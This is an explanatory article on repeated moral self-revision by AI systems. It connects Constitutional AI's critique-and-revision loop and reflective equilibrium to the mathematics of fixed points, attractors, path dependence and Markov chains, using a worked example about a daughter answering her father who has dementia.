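# Fixed points, path dependence and order effects in repeated moral self-revision by AI

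## What repeated moral self-revision is

Repeated moral self-revision is a procedure in which an AI system makes a moral judgment, criticises it, rewrites it in response, and repeats the process on the new version for as many rounds as its operator allows. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, published a four-round version in 2022 for making training data. Philosophers have long worked with a similar procedure called reflective equilibrium, in which a person adjusts moral judgments and principles to each other until they fit. In both cases, it matters where the process ends and whether it would have ended there from a different starting point.

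Suppose a man with dementia asks his daughter several times a day where his wife is. His wife died two years ago. A user asks a language model what the daughter should say, and the model answers that she should tell him the truth, because lying is wrong. When the user asks for flaws in that answer, the model points out that the father will hear of the death as if for the first time every day, and it revises its advice to say that the daughter may tell him his wife is out. In its next critique, the model objects that this deceives someone who trusts her. It then advises her to ask him about his wife and let him talk, without saying anything false. If the model keeps critiquing this advice and finds nothing worth changing, the advice stays the same.

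In symbols, the loop is

next state = revision step (present state, critique, judge)

or, with *t* counting the rounds, sₜ₊₁ = F(sₜ, cₜ, J).

The state *s* is everything the loop carries from one round to the next. Here that is a single verdict, but it could be a set of verdicts on many cases, or verdicts together with principles. The critique *c* is the objection raised in that round. The judge *J* is the model, prompt and criteria that decide what counts as a flaw and which revision to accept. The revision step *F* is the rule that uses all three to produce the next state. In self-revision, one model usually writes, criticises and judges, which makes the judge easy to overlook. But the judge's criteria can change the result. If the user had asked only what was dishonest in the first answer, and not what was cruel, the white lie might never have come up.

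| Term | Meaning | In the father's case |
|---|---|---|
| Run | One sequence of states from a starting judgment to the last round | "Tell him the truth", then "say she is out", then "let him talk about her" |
| Fixed point | A state that the revision step leaves unchanged | Another round of criticism returns "let him talk about her" |
| Attractor | A state or set of states towards which nearby runs move and in which they stay | "Change the subject" and "look at photographs with him" both turn into "let him talk about her" |
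| Basin | All the starting states from which runs end at the same attractor | Runs from "tell him the truth" and from "say she is out" both end at "let him talk about her" |
| Cycle | A sequence of states that the loop repeats without settling on any one of them | A charge of cruelty turns the truth into the white lie, a charge of dishonesty turns it back, and so on |
| Start dependence | A different starting judgment leads to a different end state, all else equal | A run that begins with the truth ends in gentle honesty; a run that begins with the lie ends in a defence of white lies |
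| Path dependence | The same starting judgment can lead to different end states, because of the order of steps or of choices made on the way | One rewrite happens to mention the father's dignity, another his comfort, and the two runs never meet again |
| Order effect | The part of path dependence due to presenting the same cases or critiques in a different order | Cruelty first and dishonesty second ends in the truth; the reverse order ends in the lie |

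An answer can be a fixed point without being an attractor. This happens when it survives every critique in one exact wording, but any small rewording starts a run of revisions that leads away from it. What counts as a repeat depends on what information the loop carries from one round to the next. If earlier answers and critiques stay in the conversation, they are part of the state because they can affect the next rewrite. The model may then give the same verdict in rounds one and three without having returned to the same state.

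Cycles are hard to recognise from a few rounds. *Convergence and Shared Reflective Equilibrium* (2023) opens with a person who wonders whether to push a large man off a bridge to stop a trolley from killing five others. This person would divert the trolley onto a track with one person on it, which suggests that pushing may be right too, but pushing would involve him more directly than pulling a lever. Two or three changes of mind don't show whether he will keep alternating between these thoughts, which would be a cycle, or eventually settle on one.

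Language models usually generate text partly at random, so the same state and the same critique can produce different next states, and the loop may have no fixed point in the strict sense. It can still have a stationary distribution, which is a set of probabilities for the states that another round of revision leaves unchanged. For example, the model might keep switching between two answers indefinitely, recommending the truth in seven rounds out of ten on average and the white lie in the other three.

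### Conversation, training, and retraining the judge

The father's case is a conversation loop. The model's weights (the numbers set during training) stay the same throughout, and when the user closes the conversation, nothing from it remains in the model.

In a training loop, the revised answers become training data for the model, while the judge stays unchanged. The state now includes the model's weights, since the next round begins with a model that has learned to give something like the revised answer without being asked to revise. Training can also change the model's answers to questions that never went through the loop.

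If developers also retrain the judge, the update becomes sₜ₊₁ = F(sₜ, cₜ, Jₜ), and a second rule produces Jₜ₊₁. The judge is then part of the state, so a fixed point requires both the answers and the judge to stop changing. Answers may look settled for many rounds and then change because the judge's standard has changed. Developers can also retrain the judge unintentionally. When the same model criticises the answers and learns from them, training it to write answers also changes how it judges them.

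### Constitutional AI as the historical model

*Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) describes the best-documented early procedure of this kind. The researchers started with a model that Anthropic had trained to be helpful and follow instructions, but not to avoid harm, and gave it questions meant to draw out harmful answers. In one example, a user asks for help getting into a neighbour's wifi, and the model recommends an app. The researchers then instructed the model to "identify specific ways in which the assistant's last response is harmful", and it wrote that breaking into the network invades the neighbour's privacy and may be illegal. Finally, they instructed it to rewrite the response without the harmful content, and the new response advised the user not to break into the network.

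The program then places the new response after the original question, in the same format as before, so that it can be critiqued and revised again. It discards the critique, so the state is just the question and the latest response. Bai and colleagues wrote 16 pairs of critique and revision instructions, which they called principles, and the list of principles is the "constitution". At every step the program drew one principle at random, independently of earlier draws. Each of the 182,831 questions went through four revisions, which produced about 730,000 revised responses.

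After reading samples, Bai and colleagues found that the first revision almost always removed most of the harm, while later revisions sometimes made further, less obvious improvements. They also scored the responses with a preference model, which learns from human comparisons to predict which response people would prefer. Harmlessness scores rose with every revision and helpfulness scores fell, though Bai and colleagues warned that such scores become less reliable at the high end. The shrinking changes are consistent with a loop that approaches a fixed point, but four rounds are too few to distinguish that from slow drift. Harmlessness scores also cannot show whether the text has stopped changing, because two quite different answers can be equally harmless.

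The wording of the critique instruction matters too, because the model must identify the ways in which the response is harmful and has no option of finding none. The procedure also does not compare a revision with the previous version and keep the better one. Such a loop has no natural stopping point, which may partly explain why the critiques in the samples from the largest model were often inaccurate or overstated.

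The program draws principles at random, so the order of critiques is also random. Four independent draws from 16 principles can produce 65,536 sequences, about a third of which repeat at least one principle. Two runs from the same question therefore usually differ in both which critiques they receive and the order. If the runs end differently, that is path dependence, but the order effect may account for only part of the difference. To isolate the order effect, an experimenter would have to pick four different principles and run them in all 24 possible orders.

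Bai and colleagues did not run that test, but two of their results are relevant to it. Using more principles made no significant difference to harmlessness scores (they expected it to make the responses more varied, but did not quantify this). Leaving out the critique, so that the model only rewrote its response, also made little difference for large models. If the critique hardly matters to the score, its place in the order probably doesn't either. These results are weak evidence about moral dilemmas, however, because many of the 16 principles resembled one another, whereas honesty and kindness conflict in the father's case.

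Constitutional AI puts a model through four rounds of critique and revision in conversation, followed by a single round of training on the results. Bai and colleagues trained a fresh model on the revisions from all four rounds, but did not train the model that had written the critiques. In a second stage, a language model compared pairs of responses under a randomly drawn principle. Its choices were used to train a new preference model, and reinforcement learning then pushed the assistant towards responses that this preference model scored highly. When that went on too long, the assistant became overly harsh or fell back on stock phrases, telling users that they were "valid, valued, and cared for". The researchers, rather than the model, then rewrote some of the principles to discourage overreaction, which seemed to help.

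In *Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI*, Kundu, Bai and colleagues (2023) later tried a single principle, roughly "do what's best for humanity", and concluded that general and specific principles both have value. With only one principle to draw, the order of principles can't vary, but runs can still diverge because the model samples its words.

All this describes research models from 2022 and 2023, and developers may train their models quite differently in 2026. *Wide Reflective Equilibrium in LLM Alignment* (Brophy, May 2025) still described Constitutional AI as relying on principles that people write and the model does not revise. The model can interpret them flexibly, much as a court can reinterpret a constitution without amending it.

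### Whether one correction goes in the right direction

Repeated moral self-revision is worth studying only if a model can correct itself once. Ganguli, Askell and colleagues tested this in *The Capacity for Moral Self-Correction in Large Language Models* (2023), using models with between 810 million and 175 billion parameters. They asked questions that invite a stereotype but can't be answered from the text, such as whether a grandfather or his grandson was uncomfortable using a phone. They asked each question plainly, then with an instruction to avoid bias, then with both the instruction and a prompt to reason before answering. The ability to correct appeared at 22 billion parameters. In the largest model, instruction and reasoning together reduced the bias score by 84% compared with the plain question.

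Another of their tests, on admission to a law school course, produced an overshoot. Asked plainly, the largest model favoured white students over otherwise identical Black students by 3%. When it was instructed to disregard race and prompted to reason, it favoured Black students by 7%. The size of the correction also depended on how much training from human feedback the model had received. Ganguli and colleagues note that such a tilt may be desirable in some contexts, for instance to make up for past injustice, but it still went past the target set in the instruction. A second round might have brought the model back to the middle or sent it to the other side again. The experiment had no second round, and the instruction came before the answer, so it shows what a model can do in one step but not what happens when its output is fed back in.

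### Reflective equilibrium

The philosopher Nelson Goodman introduced the idea in 1955 for rules of logic, though he didn't name it. According to encyclopedia.com's *Reflective Equilibrium*, he held that we justify an inference by showing that it follows the rules, and justify the rules by showing that they agree with our judgments about particular inferences. John Rawls applied the method to ethics in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). A person starts with considered judgments, made while well informed, calm and without a stake in the result, and looks for principles that would account for them. When a judgment and a principle conflict, the person can revise either. Someone who believes that lying is always wrong, but also that the daughter may falsely tell her father his wife is out, can qualify the principle or withdraw the judgment. In what Rawls called wide reflective equilibrium, the person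 also considers rival principles and the arguments for them.

An older version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Reflective Equilibrium* describes the best reflective equilibrium as one whose parts we are "un-inclined to revise any further". That is close to the definition of a fixed point, and *Making Reflective Equilibrium Precise* (Beisbart, Betz and Brun, 2021) makes it exact in a formal model where adjustment stops once neither judgments nor theory change. Rawls used the phrase differently. He called firm convictions, such as the conviction that religious intolerance is unjust, "provisional fixed points", meaning judgments that we hold steady for now while adjusting the rest but may still revise later.

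Brophy argues that Constitutional AI resembles wide reflective equilibrium in structure but revises in only one direction. In reflective equilibrium, the principles are part of the state and can be revised to fit a firmly held judgment. In Constitutional AI, the principles are part of the judge, so only the response changes. When the response stops changing, it has satisfied the principles, but the loop has not tested whether the principles should be revised in light of it.

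Rawls did not claim that reflection leads everyone, or even one person, to a single result. According to the current version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium*, he accepted that several equilibria may be open to the same person, and that the principles they end up with could depend on their first judgments or on the "course of reflection itself". He therefore allowed for both start dependence and path dependence, but set the matter aside. David Copp objected that a person can later change their mind with the relevant facts unchanged, so that the equilibrium drifts. D. W. Haslett objected that the same person's judgments and principles may fit together in several combinations at once. Drift means that an apparent equilibrium does not last, whereas Haslett's objection allows for several that do, so evidence for one is not evidence for the other.

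The same uncertainty applies to any AI system that revises its own moral judgments, and to extrapolated volition, the proposal that an AI should act on what people would want after much longer reflection. In both cases, it is unclear whether repeated revision settles and how many end states it can settle on. If there are several, it is also unclear whether the first judgment, the judge, the order of critiques or chance determines which one it reaches.

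## When repeated revision has one resting point, several or none

Whether a loop settles depends on how the revision step changes the difference between two states. If every round shrinks that difference by a fixed factor, all runs end in the same place. If some differences grow, the starting judgment can determine the outcome. A loop can also cycle or keep moving at random. The conditions for each case are easiest to see when the state is a single number, so let *x* be a model's confidence, from 0 to 1, that the daughter may tell her father his wife is out.

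### Steps that shrink every gap

Suppose that in each round the model averages its present confidence with the judge's assessment, which is always 0.6. The revision step is then

x becomes 0.5x + 0.3.

One run starts from certainty that the lie is wrong, and another from certainty that it is permissible:

| Round | Run from 0 | Run from 1 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.300 | 0.800 | 0.500 |
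| 2 | 0.450 | 0.700 | 0.250 |
| 3 | 0.525 | 0.650 | 0.125 |
| 10 | 0.599 | 0.600 | 0.001 |

The judge contributes the same amount to both runs, so each step halves the difference between their confidences. Both runs approach 0.6, which another step would leave unchanged.

The general result is the Banach fixed-point theorem of 1922. Write d(x, y) for the distance between two states. If there is a number k below 1 such that

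d(F(x), F(y)) ≤ k · d(x, y) for every pair of states,

then F is a contraction. It has exactly one fixed point, and every run approaches it. (The set of states must also be complete, meaning that it contains the limits its runs close in on.) There can't be two fixed points, because both would stay where they are and the distance between them would not shrink. There must be one because each step of a run is at most k times as long as the step before, so the steps add up to a finite distance.

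The factor k also bounds the remaining distance to the fixed point, which is at most k/(1 − k) times the length of the last step. With k = 0.5, the remaining distance is no greater than the last step. With k = 0.99, it can be 99 times as great, so an operator who stops when confidence moves by only 0.001 may still be almost 0.1 away from the fixed point. Nobody knows the k of the Constitutional AI loop, or whether it has one. Measuring it would require choosing a measure of distance between written answers, and a step that contracts under one measure may not contract under another.

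Contraction removes start dependence, but the end state still depends on the judge. If the judge's assessment were 0.2, every run would end at 0.2. Contraction also doesn't remove order effects. Suppose the model repeatedly receives one critique that moves its answer halfway to 0.6, then another that moves it halfway to 0.2. All runs end up alternating between 0.467 and 0.333, wherever they started, so the final answer depends on which critique came last.

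### Majority votes and tipping points

Now take a large panel of copies of a model, and let *x* be the share of copies that permit the white lie. In each round every copy looks at the verdicts of three copies chosen at random and adopts the majority verdict. It ends up permitting the lie if all three permit it, which has probability x³, or if exactly two do, which has probability 3x²(1 − x). Adding these gives

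x becomes 3x² − 2x³.

This step has fixed points at 0, 0.5 and 1, but runs approach only the outer two:

| Round | Run from 0.45 | Run from 0.55 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.450 | 0.550 |
| 2 | 0.389 | 0.611 |
| 4 | 0.263 | 0.737 |
| 6 | 0.077 | 0.923 |
| 8 | 0.001 | 0.999 |

Near 0.5 the curve has a slope of 1.5, so each round multiplies a small distance from 0.5 by about 1.5. At 0 and 1 the slope is zero, so small deviations vanish quickly. Starts below 0.5 form the basin of "forbid", and starts above it form the basin of "permit". The panel ends nearly unanimous either way, so an observer of a single run could easily mistake its unanimity for proof that the question has one stable answer.

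A fixed influence from outside the panel can remove the tipping point. Suppose each copy, with probability w, ignores the panel and tosses a coin instead. The step becomes (1 − w)(3x² − 2x³) + 0.5w, and its steepest slope is 1.5(1 − w). When w exceeds 1/3, this slope is below 1, so the step is a contraction and 0.5 is the only fixed point. At w = 0.2 there are still two stable points, at about 0.15 and 0.85.

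The slope argument works for any constant verdict, so a weight above 1/3 always leaves a single fixed point. A smaller weight is enough if the constant verdict is one-sided. When the copies that ignore the panel always permit the lie, any weight above 1/9 brings every run to unanimous permission. Larger votes are harder to stabilise. When the constant verdict is a coin toss, the threshold rises from 1/3 to about 0.47 if each copy consults five others and to about 0.54 if it consults seven.

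These formulas ignore chance variation, which matters in a panel of limited size. d'Amore and Ziccardi (2021), in *Phase Transition of the 3-Majority Dynamics with Uniform Communication Noise*, proved what happens when a panel of n members follows the majority-of-three rule with random errors. In their model, the coin toss replaces each verdict a member receives, with probability p, rather than the outcome of the vote. The threshold is again 1/3. Below it, if one side starts with a clear lead (on the order of at least √(n log n) members), the panel moves close to a stable split in that side's favour. At p = 0.2, the split is about 94 to 6. The panel gets there in a number of rounds proportional to log n and stays there for a number of rounds that grows as a power of n.

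When the panel starts near a tie, it still settles on a majority, but chance can decide which one. Two runs with the same starting verdicts may therefore end in opposite majorities, which is path dependence. Above the threshold, the panel's verdicts soon stop depending at all on its initial majority.

The errors have the same effect as adding members who never change their minds. At the threshold, they are equivalent to adding 250 members who always permit the lie and 250 who always forbid it to a panel of 1,000 persuadable members. D'Amore and Ziccardi had swarms of animals and similar systems in mind, and whether a language model's revisions resemble majority votes would have to be tested.

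All the steps so far have at least one fixed point. The Brouwer fixed-point theorem guarantees this for any continuous step that takes the interval from 0 to 1 into itself. No step can lower a confidence of 0 or raise a confidence of 1, so a continuous one must leave some value in between, or one of the ends, unchanged. The theorem also covers lists of confidences about many cases, because it holds in any finite number of dimensions provided the set of states is closed, bounded and convex. (A convex set contains every point that lies between two of its points.)

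Brouwer's theorem does not limit the number of fixed points or guarantee that runs reach one. A model that overcorrects by changing its confidence from x to 1 − x has a fixed point at 0.5, but a run that starts at 0.2 alternates between 0.2 and 0.8. If the step is not continuous, there may be no fixed point. For example, a model that moves to 0.8 whenever its confidence is below 0.5, and to 0.2 otherwise, never settles. The theorem also doesn't apply to bare verdicts, since no state lies between "permit" and "forbid".

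### Rising scores and cycles

When an AI revises only yes-or-no verdicts, we can show how repeated revision ends by counting, without assuming continuity. Ten verdicts have 1,024 possible combinations. If the revision step involves no chance and nothing but the verdicts carries over between rounds, a run must return to an earlier combination within 1,024 rounds. It then repeats the same sequence, so it either stays at one combination, a fixed point, or cycles through several.

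A revision loop cannot cycle if it changes its state only when the change raises the state's score under a fixed rule. Returning to an earlier state would require that state to have two different scores. With 1,024 states, the loop can make at most 1,023 changes before it stops.

However, the loop may stop at a poor result. Suppose it has verdicts on whether the daughter may tell the white lie and whether a nurse may. The judge gives 3 points if both may, 2 if neither may, and 1 if only one may. The loop reconsiders one verdict at a time. If it starts by forbidding both, changing either verdict would lower the score to 1, so it stays at 2 and never reaches 3. If it starts by permitting only the daughter, the result depends on which verdict it reconsiders first. Reconsidering the nurse's first leads to permission for both, and reconsidering the daughter's first leads to permission for neither.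 So even a loop that is guaranteed to stop can give different results depending on its starting verdicts and the order in which it reconsiders them.

The formal model of reflective equilibrium by Beisbart and colleagues uses a score called the achievement function. According to the project's own summary, DebateLab@KIT's *Making Reflective Equilibrium Precise*, the model's adjustments necessarily reach a fixed point.

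Revision can go in a circle even if the judge prefers each version to the one before it. Suppose the judge prefers the white lie to the truth because it is kinder, prefers changing the subject to the white lie because it is more honest, and prefers the truth to changing the subject because the father deserves an answer. Each comparison is reasonable on its own, but after three revisions the loop is back at the truth. No score can represent these preferences, because the truth would have to score higher than itself. The guarantee also fails if developers retrain the judge between rounds, because the score then changes.

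### Random steps and slow forgetting

If a model samples its answers and the probabilities of the next state depend only on the present one, the loop is a Markov chain. Suppose a model that forbids the white lie switches to permitting it with probability 0.02 in each round, and a model that permits it switches back with probability 0.01. Let q be the probability that the model permits the lie in a given round. Then

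q becomes 0.99q + 0.02(1 − q) = 0.97q + 0.02.

This is a contraction with k = 0.97, and its fixed point is 2/3, so the stationary distribution is two thirds "permit" and one third "forbid". It takes a long time to appear:

| Round | Probability of "permit", starting from "forbid" | Probability of "permit", starting from "permit" | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 0.175 | 0.912 | 0.737 |
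| 50 | 0.521 | 0.739 | 0.218 |
| 100 | 0.635 | 0.683 | 0.048 |

After ten rounds, 74% of the original gap remains, and after a hundred rounds, 5% remains. Someone who watched only the first ten rounds would probably conclude that the loop has two fixed points, because 82% of runs that start from "forbid" and 90% of those that start from "permit" would never have changed. The usual measure of this delay is the mixing time, the number of rounds until the probabilities are within a set distance of the stationary distribution, whatever the starting answer. With the customary distance of 0.25, the mixing time here is 33 rounds.

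A Markov chain with finitely many states has exactly one stationary distribution if every state can eventually lead to every other. If the chain also does not cycle with a fixed period, its probabilities approach that distribution from any starting point. A model that chooses between two verdicts and always keeps its first one fails the first condition, and any mixture of the two verdicts is then stationary. A model that switches verdicts in every round meets the first condition but not the second. Its only stationary distribution is half and half, but a run that starts from "permit" is back at "permit" in every even round.

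Language models ordinarily give every possible next word some probability, however small. If answers have a maximum length and each round sees only the latest one, any answer can in principle lead to any other, so the loop has a single stationary distribution. But if moving from one moral position to another takes a million rounds on average, the starting position still decides the outcome of any run of practical length. The noisy panel also has one stationary distribution, because any amount of noise makes every split possible, but below the threshold the initial majority can last for a very long time. The same loop can therefore behave as if it has several attractors over short periods and settle into one stationary distribution over long ones.

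Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction*, applied a two-state chain to tasks with right and wrong answers. In each round a model keeps a right answer with probability CL and corrects a wrong one with probability CS. If both stay constant, accuracy after t rounds is

Accₜ = Upp − αᵗ(Upp − Acc₀), where α = CL − CS and Upp = CS/(1 − CL + CS).

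With CL = 0.8 and CS = 0.3, each round turns an accuracy of x into 0.5x + 0.3, the same step as in the first example, so accuracy approaches 60% from any start. This limit is an upper bound, as Yang and colleagues call it, only for models that start below it. If every answer were correct at the start, accuracy would fall toward 60%.

The researchers tested the formula on eight models and eight datasets, including mathematics, programming and general knowledge. In each round, a program repeated the question and showed the model only its latest answer. Predictions from a single round of self-correction closely matched the accuracy over five rounds. The researchers also set the initial accuracy of one model, Llama3-8B-Instruct, to six values from 0% to 100%, and its accuracy converged to the same value each time. Questions on which the model kept whatever answer it was given were probably rare,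 because many such questions would have made the final accuracy depend on the initial accuracy.

This is good evidence that the result of a real self-correction loop can stop depending on its starting point, at least on average. But the models are old by 2026 standards, and moral dilemmas have no answer key. A model may also have more reason to correct a wrong sum than to abandon one defensible moral verdict for another.

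One special case of the formula does carry over to morality. If a perfect checker protects every right answer, CL equals 1 and accuracy rises to 100%. Similarly, if a judge never rejects one particular moral verdict, runs will settle on that verdict whether or not it is right. If each round has a 30% chance of reaching it, 97% of runs will have adopted it after ten rounds.

### Coherence optimisation

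*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (Qiu, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) uses Markov chains to study loops whose state is a whole set of answers. The loop starts with a list of questions and one answer to each. At each step, the program picks a question at random, removes its answer, shows the model all the other questions with their current answers, and has it answer the chosen question again. Statisticians call this procedure Gibbs sampling. It needs no outside feedback, and Qiu and colleagues compare it to reflective equilibrium because the model revises each judgment in light of the rest.

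The quantity that the procedure tends to increase is coherence. Suppose the model produces the answers a₁, a₂, a₃ and so on, one after another, with the earlier ones always in view. The coherence of the set is

χ = log₂ P(a₁) + log₂ P(a₂ | a₁) + log₂ P(a₃ | a₁, a₂) + …

A set of answers has high coherence, χ, when the answers make one another likely. According to the convergence theorem of Qiu and colleagues, under two conditions the revision loop has one stationary distribution, in which the probability of each set of answers is proportional to 2^(βχ). β controls how strongly the loop favours coherent sets. At β = 1 the model samples its answers normally, and at higher values it increasingly picks the most likely one. This is the standard theorem for Gibbs sampling, and Qiu and colleagues don't claim it as new. They contribute a definition of coherence for language models and relate existing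 methods of self-improvement to it.

In the example of the daughter and the nurse, suppose the model gives probability 0.54 to permitting the lie for both, 0.36 to permitting it for neither, and 0.05 to each of the mixed pairs. The loop currently forbids both lies, and the program picks the question about the daughter. Given that the nurse may not lie, permitting the daughter's lie has weight 0.05 and forbidding it has weight 0.36, so the model switches to permitting it with probability 12%. The score-raising loop would have rejected this switch, but Gibbs sampling allows it, and the loop can then go on to permit both lies. At β = 1, it permits both 54% of the time in the long run.

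At β = 4 the loop permits both 83% of the time, but the chance of leaving "neither" at a given step falls from 12% to 0.04%. A higher β makes the most coherent set more dominant in the long run, but the loop takes much longer to reach it. Qiu and colleagues warn of this and note that their theorem puts no useful limit on the number of rounds.

The theorem's first condition, ergodicity, is that the loop can get from any set of answers to any other by changing one answer at a time. The paper illustrates it with sauces for burgers and fries. Mayonnaise on both has probability 0.3, mayonnaise on only one of them has probability zero, and each of the four remaining pairs has probability 0.175. Mayonnaise on both is the most coherent pair, although mustard is more popular on burgers taken alone (0.35 against 0.3). The loop can never leave this pair, and a loop that starts with mustard and ketchup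 can never reach it, because either change would require passing through a pair with probability zero. If each pair with mayonnaise on only one food had probability 0.001 instead, the loop starting with mustard and ketchup would reach mayonnaise on both, but it would take about 700 steps on average.

The second condition is the chain rule, which requires that order make no difference:

P(a₁) · P(a₂ | a₁) = P(a₂) · P(a₁ | a₂).

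Probabilities that come from one consistent joint distribution always satisfy this, but a language model's might not. If asked about the daughter first, the model might permit her lie with probability 0.6 and then the nurse's with probability 0.9, so the pair has probability 0.54. If asked about the nurse first, it might permit the nurse's lie with probability 0.5 and then the daughter's with probability 0.8, so the pair has probability 0.40. The same pair of verdicts then has two different coherences, and the theorem's proof fails because it relies on being able to put the question under revision last.

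Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that a language model with examples in its prompt satisfies the chain rule only approximately, because the examples have to appear in some order. They don't know how large the error is, and call a formal bound on it an open question. But they point out that learning from examples in a prompt roughly resembles Bayesian inference, which satisfies the rule exactly, and that their prompts mix the examples well. They add that the procedure does not need the rule to hold exactly.

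Even when the chain rule fails, the loop has a single stationary distribution if every set of answers remains reachable. But that distribution need not favour sets in proportion to 2^(βχ), and it can change with the order in which the program visits the questions. The theorem assumes that order doesn't matter, so it is no evidence that order doesn't matter in moral revision.

The outcome also depends on whether the loop revises one answer at a time. Qiu and colleagues treat debate as Gibbs sampling with two "questions", the case for a claim and the case against it. They hold that the convergence proof still applies when both sides reply at once, each to the other's previous argument, as in their published procedure. The proof does not apply to the daughter and the nurse if the model revises both verdicts at once, each in light of the old version of the other. At β = 1 the two verdicts then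 differ 48% of the time in the long run, compared with 10% when the model revises them one at a time.

Qiu and colleagues tested the method by having a small model, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, answer 100 school mathematics problems over 40 rounds, using a faster variant that revises many answers in each round. When the model drew only on its current answers, some runs collapsed into a narrow range of responses, and results varied widely between runs. Drawing half of the new answers from the initial prompt made runs more consistent. This resembles the constant verdict in the majority example, since half of the draws no longer depend on the current state. In the best setting, accuracy rose from 25% to 36% on average, but the best round of each run averaged 46%, so runs did not generally end at their best point.

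In another test, Claude 3.5 Haiku answered 12 scientific and 4 emotional questions over 2,048 rounds. The scientific answers took on the style of the emotional ones, until the model described photosynthesis as "a sacred invitation". The emotional answers hardly changed, although they were the minority. Qiu and colleagues say they picked a setup in which the effect was especially clear, and that two others gave less consistent results. Still, the test is a warning for moral revision, because it shows that pressure towards coherence can spread one style of answering to questions it doesn't suit.

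Even if both conditions held exactly, the single stationary distribution could have several peaks, each representing a different moral view, as in the example where the model permits the lie either for both people or for neither. Qiu and colleagues leave open whether a model's training data and coherence together determine a unique best equilibrium. They suggest that people came to see slavery as wrong by noticing that it conflicted with innate human rights. But a person could also have resolved that conflict by denying that everyone has such rights. Coherence optimisation would favour whichever resolution the model already assigned a higher joint probability with the rest of its answers.

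## How many equilibria simulated moral reasoners reach

Philosophers have counted the end states of reflective equilibrium by simulating reasoners whose whole moral outlook consists of a few sentences, so a computer can check every possibility. Nobody can do the same for every coherent set of moral views that a language model might settle on. In one set of simulations, a reasoner that reached an equilibrium could usually reach only one, but two reasoners with different initial judgments usually reached different ones. In another, where reasoners encountered cases one by one, even those that started from the same rule often diverged.

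### Sentences, theories and a score

Beisbart and colleagues begin with a sentence pool, a fixed list of sentences about one topic and their negations. A fixed list of valid arguments determines which sentences follow from which. The reasoner's state consists of its commitments, which are the sentences it currently accepts, and a theory. The commitments may never include both a sentence and its negation, but they may imply a contradiction through the arguments. The theory is a fully consistent set of sentences from the pool that serve as principles. The theory's content is everything that follows from these principles, including the principles themselves.

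Freivogel (2023), in *Does reflective equilibrium help us converge?*, illustrates the model with four sentences about killing one person to save five:

- Hostages: a judge must not frame and execute an innocent person to save five hostages from rioters.
- Switch: a bystander may divert a trolley so that it kills one worker instead of five.
- Bridge: a bystander must not push a man in front of a trolley to save five workers.
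- No killing: a person must let five die if saving them requires killing one.

"No killing" implies "Hostages" and "Bridge" but contradicts "Switch". The reasoner is initially committed to the first three sentences and has no view on the fourth.

The program scores every possible state by three measures. In Freivogel's example, the total is

score = 0.55 × account + 0.35 × systematicity + 0.10 × faithfulness.

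Account measures how closely the commitments match the theory's content. It equals 1 − (m/N)², where N is the number of sentences, not counting their negations (here 4), and m is the weighted total of mismatches. A commitment that the theory contradicts or fails to imply adds 1 to m, and an implied sentence that the reasoner has not yet accepted adds 0.3. Because m/N is squared, the first small mismatch lowers the score only slightly and later ones lower it more.

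Systematicity is higher for theories that imply much from few principles. It equals 1 − ((p − 1)/c)², where p is the number of principles and c is the number of sentences in the theory's content, so any theory with a single principle scores 1. Faithfulness equals 1 − (d/N)², where d is the number of starting commitments the reasoner has dropped or reversed, so adding new commitments doesn't reduce it.

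Each round has two adjustments. In the first, the program keeps the commitments as they are and picks the highest-scoring theory out of all consistent ones. These are some of the candidates in the trolley example:

| Theory | Account | Systematicity | Total score |
|---|---|---|---|
| No killing | 0.894 | 1 | 0.942 |
| Hostages, Switch and Bridge | 0.994 | 0.750 | 0.909 |
| Hostages and Switch | 0.894 | 0.889 | 0.903 |
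| Hostages | 0.750 | 1 | 0.863 |

The reasoner adopts the principle "no killing", which contradicts one of its three judgments, because this single principle accounts for the other two. Using the three judgments themselves as the theory would fit them almost perfectly, but it would only list them without a principle that connects them.

In the second adjustment, the program keeps the theory and picks the highest-scoring commitments. The reasoner accepts "No killing" itself. Its three options for "Switch" are to keep it (total score 0.966), have no view on it (0.991), or reverse it (0.994), so it now denies that the bystander may divert the trolley. Another round changes neither the theory nor the commitments, so the program stops.

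This outcome depends on the weights. With weights of 0.46 for account, 0.10 for systematicity and 0.44 for faithfulness, which Freivogel also used in his simulations, the list of three judgments scores 0.972 and "No killing" scores 0.951. The reasoner then keeps all three judgments and rejects the principle. The weights are part of the judge in the revision loop, so the same starting judgments can lead to opposite verdicts on the trolley under judges with different weights.

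When several theories or sets of commitments tie for the highest score, the program keeps the current one if it is among them and otherwise picks one at random. Freivogel points out that these ties are the model's only source of path dependence. The program considers all the sentences together at each adjustment, so the cases have no order that could affect the result.

A tie can still matter a great deal. In one seven-sentence example from Beisbart and colleagues, two rival principles account equally well for the five starting commitments, and the program in effect picks one at random. Both end states have the highest possible score, but they contradict each other on four of the seven sentences.

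Since the program adjusts only half of the state at a time, it can also stop at a state that scores below the maximum. Beisbart and colleagues therefore define a stricter standard, here called a full equilibrium, in which no other state scores higher and the commitments exactly match the theory's content. When they tried 500 random starts with the arguments of the seven-sentence example, 95% of the end states had the highest possible score, and 75% of those were full equilibria.

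### One reasoner and two

Freivogel generated 13,000 random sets of five to eight arguments about seven sentences and their negations. The sentences had no content. For each set of arguments he drew two random sets of starting commitments, which gave 26,000 starts. He counted only full equilibria, reasoning that disagreement between poorer end states could reflect their flaws.

Of the 26,000 starts, 13,621 (52%) led to at least one full equilibrium, and 10,440 of those (77%) led to only one, however ties were broken. In the other 23%, random tie-breaking could lead the same starting commitments to different full equilibria. Freivogel then compared the starts in the 2,444 pairs where each had exactly one full equilibrium. In 648 of these pairs (27%), both starts led to the same equilibrium. Start dependence was therefore much more common than path dependence, at least among starts that could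 reach a full equilibrium.

Two reasoners can end with different commitments without contradicting each other, because one may have no view on a matter that the other has settled. Freivogel called two sets of commitments compatible if someone could accept both without contradiction, given the arguments. Among pairs in which both starting points led to full equilibria, 7% were compatible at the start and 31% at the end. Of the pairs that started out incompatible, 27% became compatible.

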